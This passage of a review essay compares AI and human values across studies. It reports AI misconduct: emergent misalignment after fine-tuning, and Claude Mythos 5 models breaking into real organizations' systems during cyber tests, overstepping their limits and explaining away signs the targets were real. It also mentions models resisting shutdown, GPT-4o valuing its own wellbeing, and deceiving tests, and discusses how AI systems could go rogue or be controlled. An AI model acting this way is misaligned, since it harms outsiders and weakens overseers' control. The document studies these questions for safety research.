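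This finding and Zhang and colleagues' could both be true, because a correlation doesn't measure how strong preferences are. If one respondent chooses three values 8%, 10% and 12% of the time and another chooses them 2%, 10% and 18% of the time, their correlation is exactly 1. A distance like W does count this difference. Huang and colleagues found that models had stronger preferences than people, and when they plotted everyone's scores, models and people occupied separate regions. Models could therefore have the same order of priorities as the average person but apply it more rigidly.

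The wording of the actions may also have raised the correlation. Proposing a meeting sounds like better advice than insisting on one's rights as a parent. If the actions written for one value usually sound more sensible than those written for another, people and models will both tend to choose them, whatever their own values.

Huang and colleagues also gave people and models a standard questionnaire that asks respondents how much they resemble the people in 40 short descriptions. The average person's answers and the average model's correlated at 0.91. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average correlation of only 0.70 with the other models, while every other pair of models correlated above 0.85. It was also the most distant of Zhang and colleagues' representative models, so its difference is probably not due to one study's method.

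### How much of the human variety is noise?

The ten models look nearly identical and the 47 people look varied partly because the models answered far more questions. Each person answered about 107 dilemmas, and any one value was available in about 43 of them. Huang and colleagues chose that number so that their estimate of how often someone picks a value would usually be within 15 percentage points of the truth. Nearly all the models answered 15,000 questions, each in five wordings. Each value was available about 6,000 times per wording, which reduces the margin to about 1.3 points.

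People were also inconsistent. When the same dilemma came up twice in a session with the options in a different order, they gave the same answer 69.4% of the time.

We can estimate the effect by imagining that all 47 people have exactly the same values. Suppose that the rates at which they choose the ten values when available have a standard deviation of 10 points. Someone with four options picks each about a quarter of the time, so the chance error in each of a person's rates is roughly:

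√(0.25 × 0.75 / 43) = 0.066, or 6.6 points

The expected correlation between two people is then:

10² / (10² + 6.6²) = 0.70

The same calculation for two identical models gives 0.997. With only ten values, the correlations for individual pairs of people would also scatter widely around 0.70. Among the 1,081 possible pairs of 47 people, the least similar pair would probably correlate at about −0.3, even though everyone in this example agrees.

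Noise could therefore produce a large part of the contrast. But on these assumptions it is unlikely to produce a correlation as low as −0.79, so some participants probably did have different priorities. Careless answers may also have added to the variety, since people stayed in the study if they passed three of five attention checks. A fairer test would give each model 107 dilemmas once each and measure how closely the models still agreed.

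### Similar verdicts, fewer reasons

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) made a more even comparison, in which models and people judged the same 500 short moral cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with most of the human judges in 88% to 89% of cases. In one part of the test, anyone who thought an action was wrong also had to choose the reasons from a list of ten principles, such as harm, honesty and justice.

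Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two judges' reasons by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number at least one chose. If one judge picks harm and justice and the other picks harm and respect, they share one principle out of three, so the overlap is 0.33.

| Judges | Average overlap in reasons |
|---|---|
| Two leading models | 0.69 |
| Two people | 0.42 |
| A person and a model | 0.35 |

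Models and people overlapped in their reasons only slightly less than people did with each other, which suggests a small displacement. The models were much more alike than the people were, so their spread was smaller. However, there were only five human judges, and the overlap figure for models and people includes several weaker open models.

The difference in spread matters most where people disagree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared models' judgments with 51,776 replies to 1,618 dilemmas on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Each model judged each dilemma as many times as people had. Where almost everyone agreed, the models agreed with them. Where people split about evenly, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from OpenAI's models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points, because the models often gave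 the same verdict nearly every time.

Some of this uniformity is expected, because thirty answers from one model would normally vary less than answers from thirty people. But when Russo and colleagues drew answers from a mixture of ten models, the average error fell only from 25 points to 22, so the models evidently shared most of their leanings. Telling a model to answer as someone of a particular age and gender did not help.

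Russo and colleagues then sorted the values that people and models mentioned in their explanations into 60 categories. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2%. Nine of the ten were the same on both lists. Autonomy was first on both, but it made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The models therefore mentioned people's most common values far more often than people did, and many of the other values less often.

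A model can seem more typical than any actual person. For *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) asked people in 14 countries to write the moral of 14 stories, each in their own language. The morals that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote were more similar to a person's than two people's morals were to each other. The reason is mathematical. If people vary independently around an average with a standard deviation of σ, a person is typically σ from the average but √2σ (about 1.4σ) from another person, so a model that always gives the average answer will typically be closer to a person than another person is. As we would expect, the models' morals also varied less between languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in 12 of its 14 morals.

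Part of the difference may be style. When Wu and Piper had GPT-4o label the morals, it found none of the ten Schwartz values in 35.9% of the human ones and 2.6% of the models'. One person's moral, for example, was that fate takes strange paths, which is hard to label as security or benevolence. When Gemini did the labelling, the figures were 4.8% and 0.1%, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the labeller. Models seem to express values in terms that classification software easily recognizes, while people more often leave them implicit. Russo and colleagues also used such software, so their figures may overstate how narrow the models' values are.

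Models look less uniform when they have to prioritize some values over others. Two models can both rate honesty and compassion as important but rank them differently. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models and 35 people from 22 countries to sort 140 moral statements into nine levels of priority, with only eight places at the top. They found marked differences between families of models.

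### Larger models

Models seem to grow more alike as they become more capable. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each question in both orders, since a model might favour whichever option came first. Then they gave each outcome x an average utility μₓ and a standard deviation σₓ, and adjusted these numbers until they predicted the model's choices as well as possible:

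probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. For example, if x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of the more capable models were more similar to one another. They suggest this is because the models were pretrained on overlapping data, which fits Pope's view that training data largely determines what sort of mind developers get.

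This result about spread does not show that the models are converging on human values, because no people answered the same questions. Some of GPT-4o's preferences look unusual for a person. Its choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly.

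Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 models rate 116 short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year. A representative sample of Americans had already rated the same descriptions from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong". For almost every AI developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the average American. They were more lenient about disloyalty and disobedience, and stricter about cruelty and unfairness.

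American liberals differ from conservatives in the same direction, so a model could differ greatly from the average American and still have values that many Americans hold. Kirgis suggests that models may judge disloyalty mildly because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train directly. He calls his results preliminary because he used few questions and only one human survey, and could not tell which stage of training caused the shift.

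Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so the trends may be more informative than any one model's position. If both trends continue, future models will be more like one another and less like the average person, as in world A of the earlier example.

### Where morality affects grammar

Models can also differ from people in how well they separate different kinds of value. People can recognize that a sentence about a terrible act is grammatical, but Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) found in *Value Entanglement* that some models have trouble with this.

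Researchers wrote sentences about 17 actions, ranging from donating a kidney to a stranger to selling fake cancer medicine, and made four versions of each, with progressively more grammatical errors. One group of people rated how moral the actions were, and another rated the grammar of the same 68 sentences. The two sets of ratings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.05). But Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about using retirement savings to provide clean water, although that sentence contained a small mistake ("my retirement saving").

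In a second set of sentences, Cho and colleagues added a background object, such as a cheap or expensive watch on a nurse's wrist, and asked models how much the object was worth. The table shows how strongly people's moral ratings of the actions correlated with each model's ratings of grammar and price.

| Model | Grammar | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.14 |
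| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.08 | 0.28 |

Moral content affected how most of the open models rated grammar, but not how the closed ones did. Both closed models in the table still rated objects as less valuable when they appeared alongside a wrongful act. In the other direction, bad grammar and low prices barely affected how moral the models rated an action.

Cho and colleagues also looked for the cause inside three open models. In each, they found a direction in the model's internal activity that tracked moral goodness, and they reversed it while the model was rating prices. In Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the correlation between the model's ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55, so moral information had apparently been interfering with the task. Models with only pretraining had overlapping directions too, so post-training cannot be the whole cause. Cho and colleagues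 suspect that such overlap helps explain why retraining a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour broadly.

The evidence has several limits. All the sentences describe the same 17 actions, so an odd reaction to a few of them could affect the result considerably. Reversing the moral direction worked but removing it had no reliable effect, and Cho and colleagues do not know why. They compared the models' price ratings with shop prices rather than people's guesses, so we don't know whether people would make a similar mistake.

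The confusion over grammar looks more like an error of judgment than a strange goal. But the models' ratings of morality correlated with people's at 0.91 or higher, so anyone who checked only those ratings would have concluded that the models and people judged almost identically.

### What the questions measure

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their survey and Schwartz's ten values were designed for people and may miss values that only a machine would have. Their scoring may also link questions to the wrong values. They used five language models to decide which values each survey question reflects, and at least four of the five were also among the models they tested. All five assigned the question about friends to stimulation and conformity, although benevolence, which means concern for the people close to us, seems a more natural choice. Stimulation was the highest-scoring value for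 many of the leading models, and this kind of labelling could raise a model's stimulation score simply because it rated friends as important. The labels apply equally to people and models, so the models did answer differently from people, but it is less certain that the differences concern the values named.

Stated values also predict choices only weakly. In Huang and colleagues' study, scores on the 40-item questionnaire correlated with choices in the dilemmas at 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people, so stated values account for about 10% of the variation in models' choices and 17% in people's. The link is not much weaker for models than for people, but most of the evidence about how far models are from people consists of stated values. Even in the dilemmas, respondents only said what someone should do, and their answers had no real consequences.

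Models' answers also depend on how the instructions are worded. Huang and colleagues wrote five versions of each set of instructions, and the models' questionnaire scores typically varied by about 9.3% of their average, compared with 2.5% for choices in the dilemmas. Translating the questionnaire into Chinese made little difference, and every model's English and Chinese scores correlated at 0.95 or higher. Zheng and colleagues found that rephrasing the instructions noticeably changed how models ranked the 140 statements. Researchers can get a more stable figure by averaging over several wordings, but a person who asks a model for advice uses only one.

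## Whether measured values hold under new conditions

Later training, an unfamiliar situation or long reflection might change a model's behavior much more than rewording a questionnaire changes its answers. Pope and Grace expect values learned from people to carry over to new cases fairly well, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect them not to.

### Agreeing on every familiar case

Suppose two systems each score a situation described by a number x. One uses the rule f(x) = x, and the other uses g(x) = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3).

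| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| g(x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 514 |

Anyone who tests the rules only at 1, 2 and 3 will find perfect agreement, however often they repeat the tests. A test at 4 would reveal the difference, but it would not detect a rule whose extra term also included the factor (x − 4).

The same can happen with moral concepts. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), imagines one AI system that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which produces honest behaviour throughout training but differs from honesty in some other cases. Schmonesty might, for example, forbid false statements but allow misleading silence. If the trainers never tested silence, they would not notice the difference, even though the system was not pretending.

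Running more tests improves our estimate of a system's failure rate only for situations like those tested. If a system passes n independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate in such situations is below about 3/n, which is one in 1,000 after 3,000 passes. But a system that misbehaves only when nobody can stop it would pass any number of tests in which people are able to intervene.

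Carlsmith points out that this argument, taken alone, would imply that no trained system could handle anything new. But image classifiers usually recognize cats in photographs unlike any they learned from. Many rules fit the training data, but training doesn't select among them at random, and experiments can show which kinds it tends to produce.

### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts one of the best-known experiments of this kind. Betley and colleagues (2025) took a well-behaved model and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then began praising dictators and recommending crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. This effect, which they called emergent misalignment, appeared in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a set of 48. It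 largely disappeared when they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got similar results at OpenAI by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. The effect also appeared in reasoning models that were rewarded for bad answers but given no examples to copy. A reward carries very little information, so these models probably already had some general representation of bad conduct that training could strengthen.

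In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to Betley's eight questions were then misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after fine-tuning on good advice about the same subjects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the change as broad but uneven. They could partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning.

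A model's overall rate of misconduct can also hide which kinds it has picked up. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds, including deception, discrimination and flattery, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*). Models with nearly the same overall rate often misbehaved in quite different ways. Models that look almost identical in a survey could therefore diverge after a little further training.

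One explanation, persona selection, is that an Assistant supplying unsafe code without a warning is probably malicious in other ways too. A rival explanation is that the adjustments that help with the narrow task also happen to change unrelated behaviour.

Several experiments support the first explanation. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity. Strengthening it produced misalignment, and weakening it suppressed misalignment. Nadaf looked for such patterns in a smaller model before any harmful fine-tuning, by comparing how the model processed the same words from a reckless speaker and a cautious one. Blocking the patterns during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

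But blocking the patterns also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it did not isolate the cause of the broad change. In Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on flawed code, and 4.5% to 8.0% were misaligned after training on the same code framed as educational. This model's answers did not show the contrast that originally suggested the first explanation.

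*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports a result that is harder for the rival account to explain. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that had learned to cheat for reward became misaligned more broadly. When they trained a model on documents that broke the association between this cheating and bad behaviour, the broader misalignment disappeared. They also found that standard safety training made the models behave well in chat-like tests but left them misaligned in tasks where they had to act. A questionnaire given as a chat could easily have missed the problem.

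The change can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to fully suppress the misalignment caused by training on flawed code. An accurate measurement of a model's values may therefore go out of date after a small amount of retraining, whether the retraining causes misalignment or suppresses it.

### A human villain or something stranger?

If bad training turns a model into a recognizable villain, its values have changed but are still within the range of human characters. Training that produced a mind with no human counterpart would be evidence that AI values could diverge more widely.

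Much of the evidence suggests that models with emergent misalignment adopt a villain's persona. One of Wang and colleagues' models described itself in its private reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona. In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith interpreted emergent misalignment as a sign that human characters shape AI psychology, as though the model had taken on the character of someone who would write bad code. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the internal features responsible for emergent misalignment, and found stories about villains and domination.

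But fine-tuning models on those documents did not reliably make them misaligned. Fine-tuning did cause misalignment when a language model had first turned the same content into questions and answers. Something about that format, or about the way models write, must matter as well as the villainous content.

The misaligned persona is also inconsistent. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model separately on six kinds of bad examples and asked each version whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system.

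| Training examples | Chose the misaligned description | Harmful answers (worst of ten tries) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical, financial or sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Flawed code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |

The version trained on flawed code picked out its own harmless answers 97% of the time but its own harmful ones only 14% of the time. Its description of its own values is therefore a poor guide to its conduct. This does not make it alien, since many people also do harm while thinking well of themselves.

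In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) offer a less human interpretation. They think harmful training damages a model's ability to represent distinct characters, as well as making the Assistant a worse character. They asked models to answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different characters. GPT-4o chose one end of the six-point scale in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 73% after training on flawed code, and 48% after training on safe code. Training on flawed code also made its answers as the same character less stable. Safe code caused much of the same instability, though, so only part of the damage comes from the harmful content.

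The goals in these experiments, such as control, money and cruelty, are all familiar from people and fiction, but the way the goals fit together is less familiar.

### Conduct outside the tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests in which they had to attack fictional targets. They were told they had no internet access, but a set-up error had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems exposed login details, which the model then used to enter a security company's database.

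In July, Anthropic said that the models apparently believed the real targets were part of the simulation, but it now thinks it relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Separate copies of Mythos 5 reviewed each piece of evidence on its own and judged that 79% of the evidence probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognized such evidence after only about 1% of its actions. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might cause harm but continued about as often as before. An unambiguous statement that the target was real did stop it from using its original route.

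Anthropic attributes the conduct to biased reasoning, in which models interpret evidence to justify what they are doing, and to recklessness in pursuing a task. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide what they had done. Both motives are easy to recognize, because people committed to a plan also explain away signs that it is wrong.

Even a familiar failing can make conduct hard to predict. A reminder to attack only authorized systems stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three steps since the reminder. Whether the model respected limits therefore depended heavily on what it had just been doing. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe.

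Later tests do not settle how newer models would behave. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is also judging its own products, although it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incident as severe, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case reported by the UK AI Security Institute. Testers in that case had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it still took unauthorized actions.

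### Can strange motives be safe?

Carlsmith wrote his essay before these incidents, shortly before he joined Anthropic. It responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that training will leave AI systems with a tangle of strange drives, that the world such a system most wants would be worthless to people, and that a superintelligent system could create that world.

Carlsmith has doubts about the first step because pretraining gives models concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, so later training can attach motives to them. Natural selection could not do this with reproductive fitness, because early humans had no concept of it. By "human-like" motives, Carlsmith means motives built from human concepts, whether or not any person has them. A machine that wanted paperclips, as people understand them, would count, so his claim is compatible with values far outside the human range.

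He argues that AI misbehaviour so far has mostly served goals people can recognize. Models have deceived people or resisted shutdown to be helpful, prevent harm or finish a task, or perhaps because they valued survival or power for its own sake. He knew of no especially worrying case in which a model went rogue for a strange long-term goal. He adds that anyone who treats alarming incidents as evidence should also count the many occasions when models behave well. The 2026 incidents fit his description, since the models were pursuing their assigned tasks.

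Carlsmith grants that a model's underlying motives may still be alien. In one set of transcripts, a model considering whether to cheat filled its private reasoning with repeated, barely intelligible phrases about "illusions" and "watchers". He finds this creepy but is unsure how to interpret it.

He mainly argues that strange motives need not be disastrous. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that an AI system with complete control of the future would need exactly the right values. But developers can aim for a less demanding system that follows instructions and refuses to seize power or resist correction. Such a system only has to recognize which actions to reject in the situations it meets. An image classifier can identify cats well enough for ordinary use even if a carefully altered picture of a gorilla makes it answer "school bus". Searching for the most cat-like image would test its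 concept of a cat much more severely, as in Jenner and Treutlein's example of faces.

Carlsmith also wants the system to refuse to lie even when one lie today would prevent five tomorrow. It would treat honesty as a condition its actions have to meet rather than a quantity to maximize. A system that cared about "schmonesty," a close variant of honesty, could then be safe, just as two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can usually trust each other.

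He names four things that determine whether a system goes rogue: how much it wants the power (A), how much it fears a failed attempt (F), how averse it is to the act itself (I), and how satisfied it is with the best permitted option (S). We can illustrate this with a simple rule. If p is the chance of success, the system goes rogue when:

pA − (1 − p)F − I > S

Let A = 10, F = 20 and S = 2. The table shows how likely success has to be before systems with different levels of aversion make the attempt.

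| Aversion to the act (I) | Goes rogue if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 73% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 6 | 93% |
| 8 | Never |

All four systems behave identically in any test where the chance of success is below 73%. Strange motives are harmless in the last system, and they are harmless in the other three as long as people can keep the chance of success low.

### The reply, and Carlsmith's reservations

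Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an obedient system is a better near-term goal than a perfect ruler, but they expect attempts to build an obedient system to fail. They answer the objection that current models are strange only in extreme cases by arguing that a superintelligent system would "constantly be in situations that are radically unlike its training environment" because it would be more intelligent and have more options. They compare this to contraception, which revealed that people had wanted sex more than the offspring evolution had selected for. In the table's terms, p would be close to 1 for such a system, and only a very strong aversion would restrain it.

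Carlsmith replies that developers can avoid making both changes at once by increasing a system's abilities while it has no opportunity to go rogue, testing it at that level, and only then giving it more freedom. They could also keep checking a random sample of its work, so that it could not tell which tasks were supervised. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares show that AI systems will make mistakes in new situations, but not that those mistakes will include seizing power.

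An audience member at Carlsmith's talk described a less orderly future, in which a company has two months to hand its research to a new kind of system it invented a week ago. Carlsmith agreed that such a change would be a great reason to worry that earlier safety methods would stop working.

A commenter on the essay raised a different objection, that without something like the approval reward Byrnes describes in people, training for results could give an AI system goals constrained only by weak prohibitions. The conduct of Mythos 5 lends this some support. Its motives were recognizable, but it put the task ahead of its reluctance to harm outsiders. Carlsmith's proposal depends much more on the strength of such prohibitions than on how human the system's other motives are.

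Carlsmith has similar reservations. A system that may not lie might find a way to gain power without lying. A prohibition with too little weight will fail when the stakes are high, and one with too much could make the system useless because it would refuse to act whenever there was the slightest risk of a violation. A system with strange long-term goals might also behave well in tests to deceive its developers. Carlsmith calls reliance on superhuman systems with alien drives "extremely dangerous" and hopes that people will use earlier, safer systems to find an alternative.

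### Would AI systems reflect as people do?

Even a system that starts with human concepts has to decide how they apply to new cases. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, compares this to how philosophers adjust general principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. This process can lead someone who starts out thinking it acceptable to eat meat to conclude that it is wrong. Unlike Huemer, Carlsmith thinks it plausible that there is often no single correct way to extend a moral concept, and that how people extend one depends on human psychology.

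Small differences in method could then add up. Suppose a person and an AI system start with the same values and have a 99% chance of agreeing at each step of reflection. If the steps are independent, the chance that they agree at all 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Later steps might correct earlier disagreements, but only if something pulls the person and the AI system towards the same answer.

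Carlsmith expects very capable systems to understand how people would extend their concepts, but he is less sure the systems would be disposed to extend them the same way. Developers can check a system's forecasts against later events, but they have no comparable way to check whether it has extended a moral concept correctly. He suggests training systems on good examples of human reasoning and letting them reflect in contained settings to see what they conclude.

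Many mistakes in philosophy do little harm, and a system doesn't need a subtle theory to know that it should not kill everyone. Carlsmith worries mainly about manipulation. An advanced system might be able to predict that a person will give opposite answers depending on how it words a question. It could not settle which wording is fair by asking the person, because that question would also need a wording. The system would have to apply the concept of manipulation to forms of influence that no human has ever had, perhaps ones too complex for people to understand.

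People might not agree about such cases either. Carlsmith accepts that different people could reflect in different ways, so "human-like" does not specify a single result. A commenter on the essay argues that developers would have to either impose one philosophical tradition on everyone or reproduce the whole variety, and finds neither option attractive. If people would converge after enough reflection, an AI system would need to start close enough to them to converge on the same values. Carlsmith thinks it is not clear that current models' characters are far from the human range in this respect.
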